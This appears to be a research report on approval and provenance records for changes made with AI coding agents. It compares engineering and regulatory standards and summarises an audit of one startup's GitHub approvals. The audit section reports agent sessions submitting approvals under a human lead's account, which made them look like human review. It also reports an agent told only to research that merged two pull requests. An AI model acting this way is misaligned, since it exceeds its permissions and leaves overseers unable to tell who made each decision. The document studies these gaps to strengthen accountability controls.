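Stronger evidence comes from a recorder that the agent cannot control. For example, Level 3 of SLSA's build track requires the build platform to generate or verify every field of the provenance where the build cannot interfere. For the pump, a separate test service could fetch r2, run the tests and sign the result with a key that the coding agent cannot use. The agent should also have no permission to turn the service off or delete its records, because a false account of an action cannot be checked against a missing record.

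Even then, the service's signed "passed" result is only partly independent if the coding agent wrote the tests, because the tests might not check whether the pump shuts down when the pressure goes above 7.5 bar.

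## What do engineering standards and laws require a record to say?

PROV lets the company that writes the record decide what an approval contains, and in-toto lets the signer decide how to word a claim. Outside software, standards bodies and regulators have more specific rules for manufacturers that send designs to suppliers, drug factories that keep records on computers, and engineers who submit drawings to cities. The European Union has added rules for certain AI systems, but those on logs and human oversight do not apply yet.

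### Approvals in STEP

ISO 10303, usually called STEP, is an international standard for exchanging product data, such as a product's shape, versions and approvals, between companies and design programs. ISO's *Integrated generic resource* (2021), the part of STEP that defines approvals, gives the example of a company that has approved one version of a product for manufacture while its engineers are still designing another.

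On a paper drawing, an approval may be a single box with initials and a date. STEP divides it into separate, linked items. Slightly simplified, with descriptions in angle brackets, Ben's approval of r2 would be:

```
#1 = APPROVAL_STATUS('approved');
#2 = APPROVAL(#1, 'release for installation');
#3 = APPROVAL_ROLE('approver');
#4 = APPROVAL_PERSON_ORGANIZATION(<Ben, pump company>, #2, #3);
#5 = APPROVAL_DATE_TIME(<6 March 2026, 15:20>, #2);
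#6 = APPROVAL_ASSIGNMENT(#2, <r2>);
```

Most of these lines follow a worked example in ISO's *Application module* (2018), in which Joe J. User approves an item for release by tool procurement. Line #2 is the approval, and the last three lines attach an approver, a time and a product version to it. If the company also needed a safety engineer's agreement, it could attach a second person to #2 with the role "safety" without changing the other lines. A refusal has the same structure, with the status "disapproved".

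Most of the items have a counterpart in the pump's PROV record:

| STEP item | What it holds | Counterpart in the pump's PROV record |
|---|---|---|
| approval | a status and a level of completion | the approval entity |
| approval status | "approved" or "disapproved", for example | the attribute ex:decision |
| approval date and time | when somebody gave the approval | generation time of the approval |
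| approval person or organisation | who gave it | attribution of the approval to Ben |
| approval role | the approver's function | prov:role in the review |
| approval assignment | the items approved | the attribute ex:approves |
| approval relationship | a link between two approvals, one of which may depend on the other | an earlier approval that the review used |

For example, Ben's approval of 7.5 bar might depend on an earlier approval of the seal's rating. ISO defines a function that follows such links and detects loops, and other parts of STEP use it in their rules. The function resembles PROV's check for two revisions that derive from each other.

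An approver in STEP has to be a person or an organisation. The approval schema has no equivalent of PROV's SoftwareAgent, so if a program approved a change under a standing rule, the file could name only the company or one of its employees as the approver. An approval that names only the company could therefore have come from a committee, an unnamed engineer or a program. The general schema also permits an approval with no approver, though more specialised parts of the standard can forbid this.

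The general schema attaches the date to the approval rather than to each approver. If Ben and the safety engineer approved r2 on different days, the file would list both people and both dates but not show which date belonged to whom, unless the labels made it clear. According to ISO, the 2018 module solves this by letting each approver have a date.

The status labels are free text, like the roles in PROV. ISO notes that the permitted use is clear from "released for production", but that the use implied by "preliminary design completed" depends on each company's procedures. A supplier that received the second label would need to know the customer's procedures to tell whether it could start making parts.

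STEP's approval items also leave out the review itself. They have no field for the test report that Ben consulted or for his reason, so a company that exported the pump's PROV record to STEP would have to send those separately. The current edition of the approval module covers assigning an approval to an activity (ISO, 2024), but the activity is what is being approved, such as a planned test, rather than the review that led to the approval.

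### Signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations governs electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep or submit. It would cover the pump change if, for instance, the pump were in a drug factory and FDA rules required the factory to keep a record of the change.

*Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. This information must appear wherever a person reads the record, on screen or on paper. If Ana signed r2 as its author and Ben signed it as its approver on the same afternoon, a reader would need those meanings to know who had checked whose work.

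A company must also keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the time of every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. If the factory's required records included r1, Ana's edit would have to leave the value of 8.0 bar readable. Squashing the merge and then deleting the branch could break this rule.

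The strictest provisions concern identity. The organisation must verify a person's identity before issuing them a signature, and only that person may use it. A signature that does not rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password, although one is enough for later signings within a continuous session. The system should prevent anyone else from using the signature unless at least two people collaborate. These provisions appear to prohibit a coding agent from clicking "approve" under Ben's account, even with his permission. An agent that could read his password from a file would also defeat the two-person safeguard, because it could sign without anyone's help.

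Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to a different record by ordinary means. A name typed into a commit message does not meet this requirement, but the code-hosting site's attestation does, because it signs the hash of r2 together with the claim.

The audit trail does not have to record reading. Ben could sign r2 with the meaning "review" without opening the test report, and the system's records would still comply. The regulation requires companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their signatures, so Ben is answerable for his, but it does not require evidence that he read the report.

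### The engineer's seal and responsible charge

US states license professional engineers, who put a seal with their name on final engineering documents. The seal has a fixed legal meaning: the licensed engineer did the work or was in "responsible charge" of it. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023) is a template for state regulations from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose members are the licensing boards. Under this template, an engineer counts as having been in responsible charge only if four conditions are "met and documented":

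1. The client made the request directly to the engineer or to someone in the engineer's firm.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the document and contributed to it before it was complete.
3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

The template requires a seal on final specifications, drawings, reports and calculations that go to a client or a public agency, so a change to factory software would not usually need one. But suppose a city waterworks hires the pump company and requires a sealed specification with the new pressure limit.

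Ben could not seal the work based on his review, because he first saw the change when it was finished and so fails the second condition. Ana is a better candidate if she is licensed and competent in the subject, because she set the task, rejected 8.0 bar and chose 7.5 bar herself. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also treats reviewing documents afterwards "without involvement in the design and development process" as insufficient in its definition of responsible charge, quoted in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The person GitHub or a STEP file would list as the approver may therefore be the wrong person to seal the work.

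An engineer can take over another's design, for example when the original engineer is unavailable, but NCEES requires the successor to perform all the professional services, including a complete design file with calculations and research into the applicable codes. Only non-professional work such as drafting need not be repeated. NCEES did not write this rule for AI, but it gives an idea of how much work an engineer might have to do on a finished design from an unsupervised coding agent.

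If the seal is digital, the signature must be unique to the engineer, verifiable and under the engineer's "sole control", and it must become invalid if anyone changes the document. A signing key would not meet the sole-control requirement if a coding agent on Ana's computer could use it. When several engineers seal one document, a note under each seal states which subject that engineer is responsible for. This is more precise than a Co-authored-by line, which applies to a whole commit.

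### Sealing work made with AI

In 2025 NCEES's governing Council adopted a statement on AI (NCEES, 2025, October newsletter). Under the statement, licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for decisions and are to check AI outputs independently before using them (NCEES, 2025, policy manual). They must not use AI to work outside their own competence. AI results should also be verifiable, with the methods, data sources and assumptions behind a decision clearly documented.

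The statement does not bind anyone until a state adopts it, and NCEES urges boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors told the state's engineers about the statement in a January letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that it was not part of Idaho's law or rules.

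North Carolina's licensing board goes further in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which requires engineers to control all the data that goes into an AI system and to be able to reproduce its output independently of any AI program. The board also tells them to keep records of the inputs and outputs, their assessment of the AI tool and how they validated the results. The records must support the engineer's claim of responsible charge. The engineer bears the burden of proving that claim, according to training slides from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026).

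To reproduce the output independently, Ana would have to work out the limit from the seal's rating and the pump's characteristics. Running her coding agent again would not count, because it might produce 8.0 bar, 7.0 bar or something else, and none of these would show that 7.5 bar was safe. The guideline therefore works even though language models can give different replies to the same prompt, but it removes much of the benefit of using AI for calculations that a person could not practically do.

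NSPE (2025) announced an ethics case that applies responsible charge to two pieces of AI-assisted work. An experienced environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and checked the main facts against journal articles. The engineer also used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare design documents for the site, but gave them only a cursory review. The client found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations require.

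NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which an engineer used AI to draft a report and designs. It judged that the engineer had kept control of the report but not of the designs, because the engineer had supervised and checked the report more closely. Sealing the designs was therefore unethical. The board compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. It found the engineer's use of AI for the report only partly ethical, because the engineer had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had omitted necessary technical citations.

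The board was less consistent about disclosure. In its discussion, it said AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit. In its conclusion, it found no professional or ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it, though it recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant part. An engineer could therefore comply with the conclusion and leave the client with no sign of AI use, much as a contributor to a code repository can omit a marker of it.

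Licensing boards have not settled how to investigate complaints about such work. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, warns investigators to expect inconsistent guidance. Cornett suggests asking whether AI was the right tool, whether it was used in the right way and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer took full responsibility. This is a personal view, not NCEES policy. An investigator would struggle to answer those questions from a sealed document alone, and would need the prompts, the draft and some record of the engineer's checks.

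### The pump approval under three sets of rules

The table shows what a record of the change to 7.5 bar would contain under each set of rules. The second column applies if the pump is in an FDA-regulated factory, and the third applies if Ana is licensed and seals a specification for the waterworks.

| | STEP | 21 CFR Part 11 | Engineer's seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs or approves | Ben, of the pump company | Ben, whose identity the company has verified | Ana |
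| Time | 6 March 2026, 15:20 | 6 March 2026, 15:20 | the date of signing |
| Meaning | "approved", "release for installation", in the role "approver" | "approval" | Ana did the work or was in responsible charge of it |
| What it applies to | r2, through the approval assignment | r2, through a link that nobody can easily transfer | the specification; a digital signature fails if the text changes |
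| The rejected 8.0 bar | a separate "disapproved" entry, if somebody creates one | the earlier value stays readable, if r1 is a required record | no field on the seal; Ana's own files may show it |
| What the person examined | no field | no field | proof that she supervised and reviewed the work; in North Carolina, also records of AI inputs, outputs and validation |

One PROV record could supply all three columns with some additions. The review activity already contains Ben's role and the evidence he had. For the seal, the record should also show when Ana instructed the coding agent, what she changed during the work, and that she reviewed the final specification. A record that began with the finished r2 could support Ben's approval, but it couldn't support Ana's seal because it would leave out her earlier involvement.

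### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the design and use of AI systems rather than the form of a signature. Its duties on logs and human oversight apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires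 deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the pump investigation if the seal failed a year after the change. Equipment that stays in service for decades is a good reason to keep the logs longer, though a company could argue that six months was enough for its purpose. Part 11 has a clearer rule, which ties the audit trail's retention period to the record's.

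Some engineering uses of AI are high-risk because of where the system works. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. Other AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety laws require an outside body to assess. Such products can include lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices.

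Writing or reviewing code is not on the high-risk list, so these duties generally would not apply to Ana's coding agent, even if the pump supplied a city. They might apply to the AI model described earlier, which estimated the probability of a seal failure so that a program could lower the pressure, because it operates while the pump is running and a wrong estimate could endanger people or interrupt the supply. The Act would then require logs of that model's operation but not of the coding agent's proposal to raise the limit, although both affect the same pressure.

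None of these duties applied in December 2026. Annex III systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier. National Law Review (2026) reports that the amendment moved the deadline for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains the articles on logs, oversight and retention.

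SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case, so a machine builder should check the amended text before relying on the 2028 date. The amendment also clarified the Act's scope (Cooley, 2026), so a company whose system was near the boundary in 2024 may need to classify it again.

### What the four sets of rules leave out

The rules overlap less than their shared language of approval and oversight suggests.

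| | Who acted? | What does the signature mean? | Could the person intervene? | What did the person examine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | a person or an organisation | labels that the companies agree on | not covered | not covered |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | one verified individual | stated with each signature | only checks that the person was authorised to sign | not covered |
| Engineer's seal | one licensed individual | fixed by law | yes, and must have made any necessary changes | partly, through documentation of supervision and review |
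| EU AI Act | usually not required in the logs | no signature required | yes, by design | usually not required in the logs |

"Usually" in the last row refers to an exception for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 requires logs for these systems to identify the people who verified a result and to include the input data that led to a match. The Act does not specify such details for a system that controls water pressure. An operator's override would probably be relevant to monitoring that system, so a careful provider would log it, but the Act does not expressly require the operator's name or reason.

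The AI Act and the engineer's seal also set different requirements for human intervention. A system can satisfy Article 14's design requirement if its operator is able to override it, even if nobody ever does. The NCEES template requires the engineer to have made every necessary change. This condition is stronger, but it's harder to verify when the final document matches the AI's draft, because the draft may have needed no changes or the engineer may not have read it. In the pump case, Ana's edit from 8.0 to 7.5 bar, with her reason, is good evidence that she exercised judgement. If the coding agent had proposed 7.5 bar and she had accepted it, her acceptance would not have provided that evidence.

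North Carolina's guideline comes closest to filling that gap, because it calls for a record of the validation. But the engineer chooses the form of the record and has an interest in making the checks look thorough. A PROV record could include Ana's calculation of the limit as an entity generated by her review, with the seal's data sheet and the pump's characteristics as inputs. Another engineer could then repeat the calculation, which would test her review better than a log showing that the data sheet was open on her screen.

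## What did an audit of one company's approval records find?

People who read a company's records usually assume that the person named on an approval gave it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) checked this assumption at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where coding agents take part in most software changes. The study covers the GitHub accounts of Manji, who is the company's technical lead, and two engineers.

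From 3 October 2026, every change that people or coding agents merged into the main branch had an approval from an account other than the author's. There were 263 of these merges in two weeks. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an AI agent had submitted it. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as an ordinary approval by Manji.

### What SOC 2 asks about software changes

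Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over areas such as security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. One of them, CC8.1 in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), is that a company authorises, documents, tests and approves changes to its software, among other steps.

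CC8.1 does not specify who must approve a change or require the approver to be human. Under the criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", which include testing and approving changes before implementation and having a process for emergencies. An auditor does not have to assess every point. A 2022 revision updated the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, takes the revised points to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work.

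Each company therefore designs its own control, which the auditor then examines. Bashi AI's control required every change entering the main branch or production to be approved by someone other than its author and to pass an automated check. The company enforced this with branch protection and used GitHub's record of the reviews, checks and merges as evidence.

The kind of audit affects how much individual approvals matter. In a type 2 SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls worked in practice over a stated period and describes the tests used. A type 1 report doesn't include that opinion, so Bashi AI's rule could look well designed in one even if an agent had submitted every approval.

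### How the study tested each merge

Manji collected all 786 pull requests that the company merged over twelve weeks and associated 657 of them (84%) with AI agents. Some of the 657 had an explicit marker. Manji inferred the association for the rest, which may include a few pull requests that no agent opened.

GitHub recorded which account had approved or merged each change, which revision it had acted on, and when. Manji used saved transcripts of agent sessions to find out whether an agent had been using the account. A session is one run of an AI agent, and its transcript includes the commands the agent issued. If a transcript contains the command that submitted an approval, the approval came from an agent session.

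The transcripts covered only sessions on Manji's computer, so the study could not check whether agents had also submitted approvals through the engineers' accounts.

Manji then wrote a program to test every merge against GitHub's records. A merge passed if it met both of these conditions:

```
approval:  from an account other than the author's
           on the exact revision merged
           before the merge

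check:     the required check, with the result "passed"
           on the exact revision merged
           before the merge
```

The audit avoided errors in the company's own change log by using GitHub's records. On 1 October, the script that merged pull requests logged four as having passed their checks when they had not. It had read each pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the exact revision. Three of the four had failed a test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

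### The results by period

The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September and enforced it without interruption from 3 October. The table excludes 63 merges of routine updates by a dependency bot.

| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Valid check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, before 28 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
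| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

The setup figures show how the team worked before the rule existed, so the low pass rate does not mean anyone broke it. The team already ran tests routinely but did not routinely review changes. Of the 391 merges, 264 had no earlier approval from another account, and 22 more had one for an older revision.

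During the transition, 18 merges failed the test. Seventeen were deliberate exceptions to the rule, most of them made under a recorded emergency change, and the other went into a working branch that the rule did not cover. Fourteen received an approval after the merge, and four never did.

All six failures after 3 October were on working branches. The main branch had none, so the control worked by the measure the company had chosen.

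### Seventy-one approvals with an unknown decider

Manji next looked at whose approval each of the 263 merges depended on:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Agent sessions using Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's, used by an agent session | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent | 57 |
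| Manji's, used by an agent session | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

The last two rows add up to the 71 merges. In 57 of these, an agent helped build the change and another agent session submitted the approval, yet GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work. The record would also appear to satisfy SLSA's two-person rule.

These 71 were part of a wider pattern. Between 28 September and the end of the study, Manji's account gave the engineers' pull requests 88 approvals that still stood when Manji counted them. An agent session had submitted each of those approvals.

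Manji recalls making some of the decisions in these cases and having a session pass them on, and leaving others to sessions instructed to review the code critically. Both kinds of approval look the same on GitHub. Most approvals went through a small program that confirmed the required check had passed on the exact revision and then approved it. The transcripts show an AI model reviewing the code beforehand, but not whether Manji read it.

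The evidence shows only that an agent session submitted each of the 71 approvals. Nobody can now establish who made the decisions behind them, because Manji kept no record of which ones a human made. The number of human decisions could be anywhere from none to all 71. The study did not measure whether the changes approved this way had more defects than the others.

The other 192 merges were approved from the engineers' accounts, but the records do not establish that humans approved them all. One engineer reported using AI agents to prepare reviews, and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers.

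In PROV, an accurate record of one of the 71 would separate the submission from the decision:

```
wasGeneratedBy(approval, submitting)
wasAssociatedWith(submitting, session, -, [prov:role="submitter"])
wasInformedBy(submitting, deciding)
wasAssociatedWith(deciding, -, changeRule, [prov:role="decider"])
```

The first dash in the last line marks the decider as unknown. A record converted directly from GitHub's data would instead attribute the approval to Manji, a Person. The pump company's search for installations without a person's approval would then miss all 71.

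### An account is not a decider

*Who Approved This?* builds on *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026), an earlier study of public repositories. That study examined 29,585 pull requests, mostly from 2025, that involved five AI coding tools. Software accounts carried out only 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a human had already reviewed the change, so the software may only have carried out a person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person might have set up an automatic merge in advance.

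Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided for themselves, but Bashi AI's records show why the true number could be higher. The earlier study classified accounts as human or automated by their type and name, so it would have counted all 71 approvals that an agent made through Manji's account as human.

GitHub's terms of service, in force since April 2026, make account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts. Manji is therefore responsible to GitHub for an approval that an agent submitted. But the terms assign this responsibility in advance, regardless of who decides, so they don't show whether Manji considered a particular change.

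Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, argue in *Agentic process evidence* that software audit trails assume "a human made the decision". They propose signed records that link each agent session to its results. These records would make Manji's matching of transcripts unnecessary, because they would identify the session behind each approval. They would not by themselves show whether the agent was passing on a person's decision.

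### Approvals of older revisions

Changes often moved on after an approval. Between 28 September and the end of the study, branch protection cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests that did not come from the dependency bot. The reasons varied:

| What happened after the approval | Approvals cancelled |
|---|---|
| Somebody rewrote the branch's history, so it no longer contained the approved revision | 51 |
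| Somebody merged the latest main branch into it | 29 |
| Somebody added other new commits | 26 |

All but one of the 84 pull requests had a new approval on the final revision before the merge. The exception was a production release during the transition, which an account approved five hours afterwards.

A cancelled approval remains visible in a pull request's history, so a company that exports its reviews to a provenance record must also export the cancellation. Otherwise, the approval will look as if it still applies.

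GitHub did not cancel any approvals on unprotected branches. On 14 October, agent sessions had prepared a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. An engineer's account approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review. An agent then merged the top seven in 58 seconds, working from the top down and merging each into the branch below.

Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged with approvals of older revisions. The required checks on those six started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. All six passed, but the results came too late to justify merging. These merges broke no rule, because the company's control did not cover working branches.

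The rule did apply when the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, was ready for the main branch. GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval of the bottom pull request. The engineer's account approved the combined revision about 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges, and the check passed before the final merge. The rule therefore protected the main branch, but an auditor reading the whole history would see Manji's name on seven merges that an agent had planned and carried out.

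### Approvals with a condition

On 16 October, just after the period covered by the figures, one of the engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a number that could be wrong but still look valid. The team tracked the fix separately. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged through Manji's account before anybody had met the condition. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them.

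The engineer's comment contradicted the official status, and the merge rule checked only the status. Manji advises requesting changes instead, because that blocks the merge until the reviewer is satisfied.

### What the two engineers said about their reviews

Manji surveyed both engineers to learn what an approval involved. On a five-point scale, they gave 3 and 4 for having read and understood every changed line, and 2 and 3 for knowing whether a colleague or an agent session had prepared a change.

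The first engineer said that AI agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings against real data or other evidence before deciding whether to approve. GitHub recorded all this as one approval. PROV could record the agents' reading, the engineer's check and the decision as separate activities, which would show that a person had tested the findings without implying that the person had read every line. Manji points out that someone who checks only what an agent found may still overlook whatever the agent missed.

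Both engineers thought reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case, a test passed in the company's automated checks but failed in three of the first engineer's five local runs, and the team fixed it before merging. The second engineer gave the example of testing boundary values, the extreme inputs at which software often fails. For the pump, that might mean running the controller at exactly 7.5 bar and slightly above. Approving the same diff again after a routine branch update took the first engineer almost no effort and added little.

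GitHub's data showed only weak signs of this difference. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after 28 September, compared with 2.7% before. This suggests that some reviewers objected more often, but not that they read more closely. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers did, but it had only two respondents, and they may have been reluctant to criticise the process because Manji is their manager.

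### What an auditor might make of the records

No auditor has assessed the evidence, so the study does not show whether Bashi AI would pass an audit. Manji expects an auditor to test changes that reached production. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, and the auditor would probably conclude that Manji personally approved them.

An auditor who knew about the agent might reach different conclusions depending on how the company had described its control. All 263 merges would meet a control that required approval from a second account, but the company could not prove that 71 of them met one that required review by a second person. Manji proposes disclosing approvals that agents submit and keeping a record showing that a person with authority owned each decision.

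CC8.1's points of focus allow for emergency changes, which matters for the exceptions during the transition. Manji therefore expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from a missing approval. According to KPMG, forthcoming revisions to the criteria should cover emerging technologies such as AI.

The study covers only one company, one repository and three people, with just two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and used an AI model to help analyse the data and write the paper. Using saved records limits the effect of faulty memory, but an outsider might have chosen different incidents. Manji suggests that one of the engineers could rerun the test program as a stronger check. The 27% figure describes these 263 merges and is not an estimate for other companies.

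### Manji's recommendations

The study ends with a checklist for teams whose agents use a code-hosting site. Only one item was in place during the study:

| Recommendation | Problem at Bashi AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own identity, and require approval from a human code owner | Agents' approvals had a person's name on them | Untested |
| Require someone other than the last person to push a change to approve it | The account that approved a change had sometimes also made the last push | Untested |
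| Put the session's identifier in every review and merge message | GitHub did not show which session had acted | Untested |
| Decide which branches the rule covers | Six stack merges relied on outdated approvals | Untested |
| Make merge programs read the required check on the exact revision | The log recorded four merges wrongly as passing | In place |
| Run the merge test regularly and report results for each branch | A single rate would hide failures on working branches | Run once, for the study |
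| Log every change to the protection rules and required checks | GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules | Untested |
| Ask reviewers periodically what they read and rely on | An approval did not show what the reviewer had done | Untested |

GitHub permits the separate identities in the first item. Its terms allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks, each set up by a human who is responsible for its actions. But a separate account does not stop an agent from approving changes, because the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore recommends using code owners to decide whose approvals count.

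GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a file in the repository can name the people responsible for each part of the code. An administrator can then require one of them to approve any change to that part. For the pump software, the file might contain:

```
*            @ana @ben
/.github/    @ana @ben
```

The first line covers the whole repository. The second covers the folder that holds the file itself, so that nobody can change the list without an owner's approval. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error, so a typo could leave some files without an owner.

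This arrangement depends on agents having no access to Ana's or Ben's account. It could also let Ana approve work she had requested. If her coding agent opened a pull request under its own name, she would no longer be the author, and her approval might be enough to merge it. GitHub prevents this for Copilot, but a company using another agent would need its own rule if it wanted a second person to review the change.

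Manji also recommends recording who made each decision, separately from the account that submitted it. The record must come through a channel that agents cannot use, such as an approval from an account only that person can access. A session identifier is also only the agent's own claim unless the system ties it to an identity that other agents cannot use.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for these technical limits. In August, an agent instructed only to research and report merged two pull requests, which the team discovered through a routine query. Of 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents, 35 had no technical enforcement. The agents' credentials also let them access the branch protection settings, so Manji recommends that only people be able to change those settings.

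Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using Manji's account. Manji planned to apply the first four recommendations before the auditor tested the company's controls, and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in its SOC 2 system description.

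## When does a record show that a person is accountable?

Accountability is a relationship between people, so a record can hold only part of it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the pump case, Ben is an actor, and the forum could be the company's safety committee, the customer or a court. The record of his approval gives the forum something to ask about, but it doesn't oblige Ben to answer. PROV's definition of an agent is less demanding, since it requires only some form of responsibility.

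*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes four barriers to accountability in computing. Many people contribute to a system, so nobody seems to have caused its failures. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Coding agents add another contributor, and blaming them is more convincing than blaming the computer.

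Being answerable is also different from deserving blame. If Ben approved r2 without opening the test report, he still has to explain why he skipped it. He might say that he was careless, or that he had 40 changes to approve that day and had told his manager he knew nothing about seals. The approval looks the same in both cases. Chung and Hassan separate endorsement, a clear acceptance of one particular change, from accountability for the code afterwards, so a team can be accountable for code that nobody on it endorsed.

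### Five steps from a record to a person

An investigator has to establish five things to hold Ben accountable for judging 7.5 bar to be safe. A record can help establish each of them, but his name on the approval isn't enough to establish any.

| Step | What a record can show | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The account was Ben's | the account, the time and the login or key | evidence that no colleague or AI agent could use it |
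| Ben made the decision | an approval through a channel that only he could use | his own account of it, or transcripts of any agent sessions |
| He saw the relevant evidence | the files and test results on his screen | signs that he took them in, such as a calculation |
| He had the time and skill to judge it | the time available, his other reviews that day, his training | how hard the problem was to spot |
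| He had the authority to refuse | a rule that blocked the merge without him; his past rejections | what happened to people who refused |

### Whose account, and whose decision?

Bashi AI's records failed at the first two steps, because agents had submitted approvals through Manji's account and nobody had noted who decided. Tools also record the same kind of act differently. Farrag and Saber studied 121 archived documents, covering four coding tools, GitHub's controls and the terms of seven providers. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person who assigned the work as co-author. Claude Code can post review replies under the user's GitHub account, where only a label in the text distinguishes them from the user's. An investigator who knew only Copilot's convention could mistake one of those replies for the user's own.

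The name on a commit does not always show who directed the work. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who built applications with coding agents. The course required both members of each pair to commit from their own accounts, so that the record would show who had directed each session. In one repository, OpenAI's Codex made all ten commits under its own name, and the history does not show which student was directing it.

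The decision to approve a change may also come long before the change. Cursor sells a product that scores the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a limit set by the customer. Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction, because a customer can delegate a check and remain responsible for it. But whoever set the limit decided about low-risk changes in general and may never have seen the change that caused a failure.

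A second person's judgement is harder to find in work by agents. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged pull requests by agents were merged by their submitter, compared with 57.6% of those by humans. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a second person did the merge. Another person may have approved some of these pull requests first, so the share without an independent check may be lower than 77.5%.

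### Seeing the evidence

Some controls require a person to act before work proceeds. For example, GitHub by default does not run automated jobs on a pull request by Copilot until someone with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but Farrag and Saber note that someone who clicks without reading also satisfies the control.

Reading the change may not be enough either. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) distinguishes results the operator could inspect directly from results the operator could check only through evidence produced by software. Trying the software in a test environment worked well for visible behaviour, but the clearest failures involved less visible functions, such as backups, monitoring and automatic recovery. In the pump case, Ben can see the number 7.5 in the code, but the test report is his only evidence of whether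 the pump shuts down above that pressure.

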